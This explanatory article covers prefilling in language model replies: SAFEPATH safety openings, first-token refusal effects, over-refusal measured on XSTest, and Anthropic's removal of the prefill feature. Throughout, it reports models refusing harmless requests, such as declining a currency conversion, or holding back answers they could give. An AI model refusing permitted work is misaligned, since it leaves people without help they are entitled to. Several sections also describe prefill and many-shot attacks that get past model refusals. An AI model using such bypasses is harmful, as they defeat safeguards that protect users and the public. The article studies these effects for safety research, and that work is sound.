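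Chen and colleagues saw the same persistence when they deleted the thoughts altogether. DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned afresh and solved 46% of the AIME problems when it could write freely after the gap, but solved none when the text was prefilled with "Thus, the answer is". That prefill leaves no room for steps, as in the 2022 baseline, but developers of reasoning models have since made reasoning the default without it. Prefilling an empty thought, a "Wait" or a page about photosynthesis therefore changes how long the model reasons and what about, but it would have reasoned anyway.

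## Opening a model's reasoning with a safety reminder

A developer can also choose an opening to make a model safer. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to begin their thoughts about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first", which echoes the 2022 phrase "Let's think step by step". One model's rate of harmful answers fell from 36.2% to 7.7% after 90 seconds of training. Later tests found that such models can also refuse many harmless requests, so the phrase may make them refuse more often without improving their judgment about what to refuse.

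### Eight tokens of training

The researchers used two R1-Distill models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both weakly protected to begin with. The phrase is eight tokens long, $s_1$ to $s_8$, and comes right after the marker that opens the thinking block. For each harmful request $x$, training raised

$$\sum_{t=1}^{8} \log p(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

and left the rest of the reply alone. Recovery training teaches a model the refusal itself. Here the model learns only how to begin, and what follows has to come from abilities it already has.

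With SAFEPATH, the researchers trained the larger model on 40 harmful requests and 40 solved mathematics problems, which took 1.5 minutes. Training on plain refusals took 435 minutes, and training on safe chains of thought from a bigger model took 462. The comparison favors SAFEPATH because the researchers ran it for 20 updates and the two alternatives for 10,000.

They also tried a version with no training, which prefills the phrase in every thinking block, whatever the request. The table gives results for the larger model, in percent. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

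| Test | Original | Plain refusals | SAFEPATH | Phrase prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 37.3 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 36.2 | 16.5 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| MATH-500 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| GPQA | 44.4 | 41.4 | 48.0 | 52.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 53.3 |

The StrongREJECT test used only 60 requests, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 5%. BeaverTails, with 1,000 requests, is more reliable. SAFEPATH reduced harmful answers more than plain refusals did and lowered AIME scores far less, though its MATH-500 score was slightly worse. The smaller model's harmful answers on BeaverTails fell from 41.4% to 12.7%, with almost no drop in its math scores.

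Prefilling the phrase reduced harmful answers roughly half as much as training on BeaverTails did, but it requires no training. In five R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the phrase more than halved the average rate of harmful answers in all but the smallest, and average reasoning scores changed by less than three points. An empty thinking block, which other researchers had used to save tokens, cut harmful answers further, to between 3% and 7%. But it lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 70.0% to 13.3%, while the model scored 73.3% with the phrase.

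Position mattered here too. When Jeung and colleagues put a similar reminder at the end of the thoughts, the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT was higher than with the phrase at the start, by 30 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 18 points in the other. By the end, the answer is conditioned on a chain of thought that may already include a way to comply.

The phrase also benefits from being vague, because "Let's think about safety first" can lead to an answer as easily as to a refusal. The researchers trained the larger model in the same way to begin with "I think it's a harmful request" or with a statement that it couldn't answer for safety reasons. Harmful answers on BeaverTails fell to 2.7% and 2.0%, but MATH-500 scores fell to 47.6% and 75.8%. The models had started using these openings on mathematics problems, and one declined to convert some currencies. The SAFEPATH model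 had also started using its safety phrase on harmless questions, including the currency problem, but it then remarked that exchange rates should be accurate and up to date, and solved the problem.

### When someone else writes the first thought

Someone else can prefill different words in place of the phrase. Jeung and colleagues tested this by prefilling the thinking block with an agreeable sentence. With this prefill, the original 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 18.1% of BeaverTails requests, the model trained on plain refusals to 25.7%, and the SAFEPATH model to 8.6%.

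The refusal-trained model had learned to begin its reasoning with a fixed sentence declining the request, and the prefill replaced that sentence. Without the prefill, the model gave harmful answers 16.5% of the time, so much of its safety seems to have depended on that opening. SAFEPATH also trains only an opening, but its model repeated the phrase later in the reply without being trained to. It wrote the phrase an average of 1.7 times per reply on StrongREJECT, and more than eight times when another program kept rewording the request to get past its defences. Repeating the phrase gives a model further chances to change course after a bad start.

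The 18.1% is a strange baseline, however, because the original model gave harmful answers to 36.2% of BeaverTails requests without any prefill. The prefill was meant as an attack but apparently halved the rate. The smaller model's rate also fell, from 41.4% to 26.2%. The changes within each trained model are easier to interpret. With the prefill, the refusal-trained model's rate rose by nine points and the SAFEPATH model's by one. But in the 7-billion-parameter versions, the refusal-trained model's rate stayed at 32%, while the SAFEPATH model's rose from 12.7% to 18.6%. SAFEPATH still had the lowest rate under the prefill in both sizes, but judging by the 8.6% alone would overstate how consistently it resisted prefilling.

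### One word in place of "Okay"

SAFEPATH's phrase reads like an invitation to reflect, but a single word can do as well. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found this while looking for the point at which reasoning models stop refusing. They compared R1-Distill models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. In each instruction-tuned model they found a direction $v_l$ at every layer $l$ that was associated with refusal. They then measured how strongly the hidden state $h_{l,t}$ at each token $t$ pointed that way, averaged over the model's $L$ layers:

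$$S_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t} \cdot v_l$$

While the models read a harmful request, the signal was roughly similar in the instruction-tuned and reasoning models. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the instruction-tuned ones. The gap widened by 189% of the signal's average size in the Llama pair and by 100% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, but by only 20% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

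The drop may partly reflect which word comes next. R1-Distill models open most replies to harmful requests with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they end up refusing, while the instruction-tuned models tend to open with an apology. The signal in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model also dropped for harmless requests. So a weak refusal signal at that position doesn't mean the model will comply.

Yang and colleagues tested the first token's effect more directly by prefilling the model's thoughts with safety wordings of one to eight tokens. The single word "Safety" cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one. SAFEPATH's full phrase reduced them less, to 10.5% and 24.6%. The results showed no steady trend with length, and the best wording had three tokens for one model and five for the other.

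The single word "Safety" can't contain an argument about the request, though the model may write one after it. Starting with that word both mentions safety and removes "Okay", and either change could have helped. The researchers didn't try an unrelated word in the same place, so how much the word's meaning matters is unclear.

Yang and colleagues also tried a token that isn't a word. A model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers added one new token and trained only its numbers on 1,000 examples, leaving the rest of the model fixed. With this token at the start of the reply, harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell to 2.2% in the larger model and 4.8% in the smaller one. When they trained a token the same way for the start of the prompt, the rates were 41.9% and 64.9%, higher than with no token. A gap this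 large is good evidence that the start of the reply gives unusual control over refusals, although the training settings may have suited one position better than the other.

The effect was weaker against attacks that disguise the request. On WildJailbreak, a set of such requests, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 23.2% of them with the learned token. Yang and colleagues suggest that their token helps when the model has recognized the harm but fails to act on it, and that a disguise can stop the model from recognizing the harm.

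### Harmless requests refused

Jeung and colleagues reported no test of over-refusal, but Yang and colleagues tested for it with XSTest. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on StrongREJECT and the percentage of errors on XSTest.

| Model and test | Original | Phrase prefilled | SAFEPATH | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, harmful answers | 37.3 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
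| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, XSTest errors | 5.2 | 22.4 | 74.8 | 11.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, harmful answers | 49.2 | 24.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, XSTest errors | 13.2 | 38.0 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful answers | 5.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, XSTest errors | 1.6 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.2 |

SAFEPATH made the Llama-based model nearly useless for questions that merely sound dangerous. It harmed Qwen3-8B much less, perhaps because that model was already fairly safe and SAFEPATH had less to change. The phrase accounts for only part of the damage. Prefilling it on every request led to only 22.4% errors in the Llama-based model, so the training must have done more than insert the phrase once. Training may have made the model repeat the phrase or changed what it writes afterward.

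In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied SAFEPATH to the same Llama-based model as a comparison for their own method, and found that it had little effect. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 54.0% to 51.4%, and refusals on XSTest stayed at 0.4%. Yang and colleagues had updated the whole model, but Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This is the likely reason for the different results, since twenty small updates of that kind may not have taught the model to write the phrase.

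The three groups also disagree about reasoning. The table gives the Llama-based model's scores before and after SAFEPATH, in percent.

| Test | Original study | Full retraining (Yang) | Low-rank retraining (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4 → 84.0 | 75.2 → 72.8 | 87.4 → 87.4 |
| GPQA | 44.4 → 48.0 | 46.0 → 43.4 | 48.1 → 47.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3 → 50.0 | 40.0 → 23.3 | 47.5 → 43.3 |

The unmodified model's MATH-500 score differs by 15 points between the first two columns, so the groups must have tested it under different conditions, and only the changes from each group's baseline are comparable. With SAFEPATH, the model solved one fewer of the 30 AIME problems in the original study and five fewer in Yang and colleagues' study. On GPQA, the original study found a small gain and Yang and colleagues found a small loss. SAFEPATH probably reduces reasoning ability somewhat, but 30 problems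 are too few to say how much.

### Telling requests apart

If the phrase makes a model deliberate, the model should refuse more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. If the phrase only sets a different default, refusals of both should rise together. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two effects with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

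$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A lower $c$ means it refuses both kinds more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these measures to developers' standing instructions in 13 models. In every model, instructions that stressed refusing gave a lower $c$ than instructions that stressed answering. The effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent.

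The same formulas work for prefills. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, prefilled SAFEPATH's phrase in four reasoning models. Their tests were difficult because many harmful requests were disguised and the harmless ones looked suspicious. The first two columns of figures give their percentages without and with the phrase, and the last two give the values of $d'$ and $c$ calculated from them.

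| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 68.2 | 6.0 → 13.5 | 0.43 → 0.63 | 1.34 → 0.79 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 → 30.7 | 21.2 → 49.1 | 0.26 → 0.53 | 0.67 → −0.24 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 31.9 | 38.5 → 71.9 | 0.36 → −0.11 | 0.11 → −0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 → 22.5 | 44.9 → 48.8 | 0.76 → 0.79 | −0.25 → −0.36 |

All four models became more inclined to refuse. Qwen3 and Olmo also got slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, a third model stayed the same, and Phi-4-Reasoning ended up refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind largely push models towards over-refusal. These figures mostly support that conclusion, though the small gains in Qwen3 and Olmo may be real.

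Yang and colleagues' results suggest the same thing, if every reply that isn't harmful counts as a refusal. Prefilling the phrase barely changed $d'$ in the two R1-Distill models, from 1.95 to 2.01 in the larger and from 1.14 to 0.99 in the smaller. The learned token raised it to 3.21 and 1.99, respectively. So intervening at the first token can improve a model's judgement of requests, but SAFEPATH's wording seems to improve it little.

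A general instruction to reason doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the requests to their refusal-trained models. Over-refusal changed only slightly, and in no consistent direction.

### Does the model make up its mind while thinking?

The case for deliberation comes from the written thoughts of reasoning models. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) labelled passages of these thoughts in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* Passages in which a model questioned itself, for example by asking whether the request broke a safety policy, were common before safe answers and almost absent before unsafe ones. They were also more likely than other passages to be followed immediately by a decision to respond safely.

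Kim and colleagues therefore inserted such questions partway through the thoughts, where the model gave its next token a very high probability and so seemed unlikely to change course on its own. On one set of harmful requests, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's share of safe answers rose from 53% to 90%, but its refusals on XSTest also rose, from 4.4% to 19.2%, and its MATH-500 score fell from 88.4% to 86.2%. When they always inserted a reminder in the thoughts, every answer was safe, but XSTest refusals reached 31.6% and the MATH-500 score fell to 79.6%.

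*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an even more specific turning point. R1-Distill-Llama-8B began its thoughts by restating the request, and in 26 of 30 replies the next sentence showed whether the answer would be safe. The researchers trained the model to use its restatement more when writing that sentence. With 20 harmful tokens prefilled, the trained model gave harmful answers 12.4% of the time, compared with 24.0% after ordinary safety training and 70.2% for the original model. But the score for answering XSTest's harmless requests fell from 96.8% to 78.2%.

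However, a sentence can signal a decision without causing it, and Ri and colleagues found signs that the decision often comes earlier. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the hidden state at the first token of a model's thoughts. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the probe picked out the refused one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. The first word itself helped little or not at all with the prediction, because the models open most thoughts in much the same way. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

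Deciding early isn't necessarily a flaw, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless and a good judge would decide them at once. The decision can also still change. Prefilling a few words changed the outcome for a large share of harmful requests in Olmo. The probe's prediction applies when the model writes its own opening.

To see whether later thoughts mattered, Ri and colleagues cut the thoughts off after 20% of their length and sampled eight final answers. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was below 0.2 in every model, about the value for a 95% to 5% split. The answer was therefore largely settled by that point, though this doesn't rule out that further thinking could have changed it. With thinking switched off, the usual outcome stayed the same for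 70% to 97% of requests. No model got better at handling both harmful and harmless requests when it was allowed to think.

The researchers also found that 15% to 34% of the chains of thought contained a turn from refusing to complying or the reverse. For each turn, they sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after. In 71% to 92% of cases, the turn made no significant difference to the outcome, mostly because the model was already almost certain to refuse or almost certain to comply. The other turns nearly always changed the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does occasionally occur.

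SAFEPATH's phrase made turns even rarer. In Olmo, the average number of turns per chain of thought fell from 1.43 to 0.56, and the number that affected the outcome fell from 0.19 to 0.03. Both numbers also fell in the other three models. If the phrase worked by making models weigh a request more carefully, turns that affect the outcome should have become more common. Their decline is the strongest evidence that the phrase mostly sets a different default, at least in open-weight models of moderate size.

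*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar lack of deliberation in most frontier models. On 1,000 harmful requests, their reasoning usually stayed safe throughout, like a "rubber-stamp". When it turned harmful, the final answer tended to be harmful too.

Training on complete reasoned refusals might be more likely to teach deliberation than training on eight tokens. Lee and colleagues had models write such refusals by telling them that a request was harmful and that they should refuse it, then trained the models on the results without that instruction. When the researchers removed the reasoning from these examples and kept the refusals, the average of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's harmful-answer and over-refusal rates rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. The reasoning evidently helped, although the smallest Qwen3 model did slightly better without it.

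On Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues' full method raised refusals of harmless requests in XSTest only slightly, from 0.4% to 1.2%. When Ri and colleagues applied it to the same model, the model became much safer, and the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 86.9% to 30.9%. But its refusals on their harder set of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

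## Anthropic's prefill feature and its withdrawal

Anyone can write the start of an open-weight model's reply, but users of a closed model can do so only if its owner lets them. For more than two years, Anthropic let programmers who paid for access to Claude supply the first words of a reply, and it encouraged them to try this in its documentation. In February 2026 the company released Claude Opus 4.6 without the feature, and it has not brought prefilling back in later models.

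### A sentence buried in 470 pages

Anthropic's showcase for prefilling came out of a bad test result. Claude 2.1, which was new in late 2023, could take in 200,000 tokens at once, which Willison (2023) estimates at around 500 pages in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. An outsider checked whether the model could find a single sentence in that much text, known as a needle-in-a-haystack test. According to AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, the tester took a 470-page collection of Paul Graham's essays about startups and pasted in an unrelated sentence, which said the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Claude did very badly when asked simple questions about that sentence.

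Anthropic reran the experiment with some new tests and published its findings in December 2023. Claude 2.1 scored 27% on Anthropic's version. When the researchers added "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" after the label "Assistant:", which marked the start of the reply, the score rose to 98%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports that Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 on complex, realistic questions about long documents to reduce inaccuracies. According to the company, the model had learned not to answer when a document didn't contain enough to justify an answer, and a single out-of-place sentence seemed not to be enough. In one test, the researchers hid a sentence declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" in a legal text. Claude would not confirm the holiday when asked, but it did with the prefill.

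Claude 2.1 had also been cautious when Anthropic asked it 150 factual questions, many too hard for a language model to answer reliably. It was much more likely than Claude 2.0 to reply that it didn't know, for example when asked for the fifth most populous city in Bolivia. The questions tested the model's memory rather than its reading, so they support the diagnosis only indirectly.

The sum over openings gives a rough idea of how often the model held back. Suppose that a reply which declined to answer always counted as wrong, and that a reply which attempted an answer was right 98% of the time, as with the prefill. If $a$ is the share of replies that attempted an answer, then

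$$0.98\,a = 0.27, \qquad a \approx 0.28$$

On these assumptions, Claude could nearly always find the sentence but declined about 72% of the time. The prefill would then have worked by removing the opportunity to decline. The prefill introduces a quotation, so the natural continuation after the colon is a sentence from the document. Once the model has quoted the right sentence, its answer is conditioned on that quotation. Kwon's experiments with harmful requests suggested the same pattern, in which a model hardly ever refuses after its reply has begun by promising content.

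Reluctance may not fully explain the improvement, since The Decoder reports that the prefill also improved answers based on single sentences that did fit their document, where the model had less reason to hold back. Finding and copying a quotation may also help the model answer. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (September 2023) had already tested that idea by having the model extract relevant quotations before it answered. Comparing the prefill with a neutral opening would have helped separate the two effects.

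A user of OpenAI's forum, in *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting*, wrote that the phrase was reminiscent of "Let's think step by step". The comparison is good, but the result also resembles the bypassed refusals. In both cases, developers had trained a model to hold back in certain situations, and a few words at the start of its reply overrode that training. The caution that the phrase overrode guarded against mistakes, and overriding it harmed nobody.

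The prefill might still do harm outside the test. The hidden sentence was always present, so the 98% does not show what happens when a document contains no answer. The prefill implies that a relevant sentence exists, which could lead the model to quote an irrelevant one. Some readers of a legal text might also prefer a model that hesitates over a stray line about needle hunting.

### Braces, preambles and Sherlock Holmes

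Anthropic cited the Claude 2.1 result as an example of "highly effective prefilling" in *Prefill Claude's response*, its programmers' guide to the feature. Most of the uses in the guide were more ordinary.

The main use of prefilling was to get an answer in a fixed format. Programs often need data as JSON, a notation that puts labelled values between braces. In the guide's example, a shop wants to extract a product's name, size, price and colour from a paragraph of advertising. A later edition from Anthropic prints two replies to this request. Without a prefill, Claude introduces the data, gives it as JSON, repeats it as a list and offers further help. With an opening brace as the prefill, it continues with the product's name and stops after the closing brace. The model returns only the continuation, so the program has to add the opening brace back.

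The brace also prevents the polite sentence or two that a chat model tends to put before its answer. Those sentences break a program that expects data from the first character.

Another use was to keep Claude in character. In the guide's example, Claude has been playing Sherlock Holmes for fifty turns when the user shows it a picture of a muddy shoe. In one version of the reply, Claude opens with "As an AI assistant" and drops the character. In the other, the prefill is the detective's name in square brackets, and Claude deduces from the mud that the shoe's owner has been in Hampstead. The second version also includes instructions to play the role, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the name. But the prefill does take the place of a stock opening, much as other prefills take the place of an apology.

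If a prefill ended with a space, the software returned an error. The guide doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that most tokens for English words include the space before them. After a prefill that ends with a space, the model would have to continue with a token that doesn't include one, and such tokens rarely follow a space in the training data.

Prefilling also didn't work with extended thinking, a mode Anthropic introduced in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7. In this mode, Claude writes a chain of thought before its answer, so a prefilled answer would begin where the thinking should go.

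But Anthropic was still extending the feature in January 2025. That month it made prefilling available to programmers who connect Claude to tools, meaning other programs the model can call, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

### February 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. According to the release notes, the model "does not support prefilling assistant messages". Anthropic listed the removal as a breaking change, one that can stop existing programs from working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February with the same restriction.

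The server now rejects a request with a prefill and returns a 400 error, the standard code for an invalid request. This happens before the model writes anything, so the outcome doesn't depend on how well the model would resist the prefill. Requests sent through Amazon's cloud service were rejected too.

Anthropic left prefilling available in older models but has been retiring those models. In September 2026 it scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement for 30 November. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers sixteen models, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 predates the change. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, in October and warns in the release notes that programs that prefill Haiku 4.5's replies can fail with the new model. An old web address for the prefilling guide now shows only Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview*.

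The one reason the current guide gives for the removal is that Claude has become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so most tasks that used prefilling no longer need it. That explains why most customers could manage without the feature. It doesn't really explain why Anthropic blocked it, since a feature that few people need can stay available for those who do.

The growth of thinking modes doesn't explain the timing either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 confirms that the model can still answer without extended thinking, so prefilling could have remained available in that mode. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is different because its thinking mode is always on, so the old rule against combining prefills with thinking would have excluded them anyway.

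Security is an obvious possible reason for the withdrawal, because Anthropic knew that people could misuse the feature. In its May 2025 system card (a report on testing and safety) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company reported that prefills were "sometimes effective at eliciting harmful behavior" in several of its tests. An early version of the model was seriously vulnerable to prefills. Targeted countermeasures reduced the problem, but the released model was still slightly more vulnerable than earlier models.

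According to the system card, only programmers could exploit this weakness, because users of the Claude chat application could not prefill replies. Anthropic also wrote that its protections against the gravest dangers did not depend on the model's own behaviour, because it had separate safeguards. The company removed the feature nine months later, but its guide does not link the removal to these attacks, and the timing alone doesn't establish a motive.

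Blocking prefills also leaves a related weakness in place, because programmers can still write the assistant's earlier turns in a conversation. The 2025 system card describes attacks that fill a long conversation with invented harmful replies before making a new request. These conversations end with a user's message, so the new rule does not block them. On one test, Claude Opus 4 complied with such requests about 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as the models before it.

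### What replaced it

The current guide lists five things that people did with prefills and suggests a substitute for each.

| Purpose of the prefill | Anthropic's substitute |
|---|---|
| Force a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, or a plain request for the format |
| Skip the preamble | An instruction to leave it out, and software to delete any that remains |
| Avoid unnecessary refusals | A clearly worded request |
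| Resume an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes where the reply broke off |
| Repeat reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn, or information supplied through tools |

Structured outputs are the only substitute that gives a firmer guarantee than the prefill did. The programmer supplies a schema, a formal description of the answer's required fields and their allowed values. Anthropic introduced the feature as a trial in November 2025 and made it standard for its 4.5 models on 29 January 2026, a week before it launched Opus 4.6.

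The release notes mention compiling a grammar, which suggests the usual method, constrained decoding. At each position $t$, the software works out the set $A_t$ of tokens that the schema allows next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

$$p'(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})} \quad \text{for } y_t \in A_t$$

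Suppose a program uses a model to sort customers' letters, a schema limits the answer to "complaint" or "praise", and each word is one token. Without the schema, the model gives "This" a probability of 0.80 as the first token, "complaint" 0.15 and "praise" 0.05. The schema rules out "This", and dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.20, raises them to 0.75 and 0.25.

A prefilled brace fixes the first token and leaves the rest to the model, which can still misspell a field or add a comment at the end. Constrained decoding restricts every token, so the result always fits the schema. The values can still be wrong, because a schema can require a price but can't ensure that it is correct. A schema also doesn't help someone who wants ordinary prose to open with particular words.

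The programmer now has to rely on an instruction for that, and the model may not follow it. Anthropic allows for this in its advice on preambles, which includes deleting any that still appear.

Resuming an interrupted reply has also become clumsier. With a prefill, the programmer could send back the unfinished text and the model would continue from the next token, even mid-sentence. Now the programmer quotes the end of the old text in a user message, and the model writes a new reply, which may repeat a few words or change the format. The programmer then has to join the two parts.

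In the guide's entry on refusals, Anthropic acknowledges that customers used prefills to get past refusals, as did the attacks in its system card. A prefill displaces a refusal whether the request is harmless, like the customers', or harmful, like the attackers'. The guide's answer is that Claude now refuses more appropriately. The system card for Opus 4.6 supports this, reporting a lower rate of excessive refusals than in other recent Claude models.

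### Broken programs and lost experiments

The change surprised some programmers. In *Discourse AI*, a discussion about a chatbot for online forums, a user asked why a bot that had worked with Claude 4.5 failed with 4.6. The error message they quoted ended with "The conversation must end with a user message."

In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax described the removal as "No deprecation period, just gone" and complained that a large program may contain prefills in many places, which take work to find and rewrite. The complaint about notice is fair for anyone who wanted the new model at once, because the release notes announced the model and the removal on the same day. Anyone who stayed with an older model had until its retirement.

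ProAndMax wrote a small package to avoid that work. It intercepts each request and replaces the prefill with an instruction to begin the reply with the same words. Old programs then run without an error, but the reply is no longer guaranteed to start with those words.

Programmers later lost other ways to control Claude's output. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, several models have rejected changes to the sampling settings, which control how randomly each token is chosen. From September, programmers could no longer force Claude Fable 5.1 and other new models to call a tool. Forced calls had been another way to get data in a fixed form, and these models can now answer in prose instead. Anthropic again points programmers to structured outputs, and to a strict mode which guarantees that any tool call the model makes fits its schema.

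Outside researchers can no longer use the public service to test whether a newer Claude model notices words that someone else put at the start of its answer, as Wang, Mahajan and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.5 in part of their experiment. A schema can't replace prefilling for this test. Anthropic also found prefills useful in its own research. For the 2025 system card, its automated agents searched for bad behaviour in Claude and could write the start of the model's answers and its thoughts.

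### A separate rule about thinking blocks

In September 2026 Anthropic began to restrict a different kind of editing, a change that is easy to confuse with the withdrawal of prefill. When Claude reasons before it answers, the service returns its chain of thought as an encrypted thinking block, which the programmer can't read. In a conversation with several turns, the programmer's software sends the block back each time with the earlier messages so that the model can use its previous reasoning.

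Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the new rule, which requires the text before a thinking block to stay as it was when the model wrote the block. The service returns an error if an earlier message, the standing instructions or the list of tools has changed. Programmers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, but the model then answers without the reasoning in them.

The rule started with Claude Fable 5.1 and at first applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August. It covers every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. With several recent models, only the account that created a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use the block.

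Anthropic does give a reason related to misuse for this change. Some companies train their own models on a stronger model's output without permission, a practice called illicit distillation, and the chain of thought is especially valuable to them. A user could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to reveal reasoning that the encryption was meant to hide. Anthropic adds that a model trained this way can acquire dangerous abilities without the stronger model's safeguards.

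The prefill rule applies at the end of a conversation, where the model is about to write, while the later rule applies in the middle, where the model has already written something. The later rule doesn't forbid people from supplying Claude's words, and it wouldn't have stopped a prefill in a new conversation. Its stated purpose also doesn't explain why Anthropic had withdrawn prefilling seven months earlier.

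Both rules affect one of the substitutes for prefilling. Anthropic had advised people who used prefills as reminders to put the reminders in the user's turn instead. That still works for a new message, but a program that inserts reminders into earlier turns may now invalidate the thinking that came after them.

### Where prefilling remains

DeepSeek's service has a setting that makes the model begin its reply with the programmer's text, and Mistral, a French developer, has offered a similar one. A company that hosts its own models can allow prefills without relying on the model alone to refuse misuse. For instance, it can run classifiers that check the request or the finished reply. Anthropic already runs such classifiers on Claude Fable 5, on requests and while the model writes.

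DeepSeek also has less to gain from a ban than Anthropic, because it publishes the parameters of many of its models, and anyone who runs one of these models themselves can prefill its replies. A ban on the hosted service would prevent only customers without the necessary hardware from prefilling, though the largest models need a lot of it.

The error that Anthropic returns for a prefilled reply comes from a check in the software around Claude. The model itself still continues partial replies, as any language model must in order to write more than one token. DeepSeek could not remove prefilling from a published model, because people can run the model without such a check.

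The developer of an open-weight model can leave prefilling out of the software it supplies, but users can write their own software or assemble the text by hand with the right markers. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In February 2026, the month Anthropic withdrew the feature, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine reported that all the major open-weight models they tested were susceptible to prefill attacks.

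A closed service can block prefilling with one rule. Developers of open-weight models can at best make it less effective by training against shallow safety alignment, for instance with recovery examples, and users can undo this with further training.
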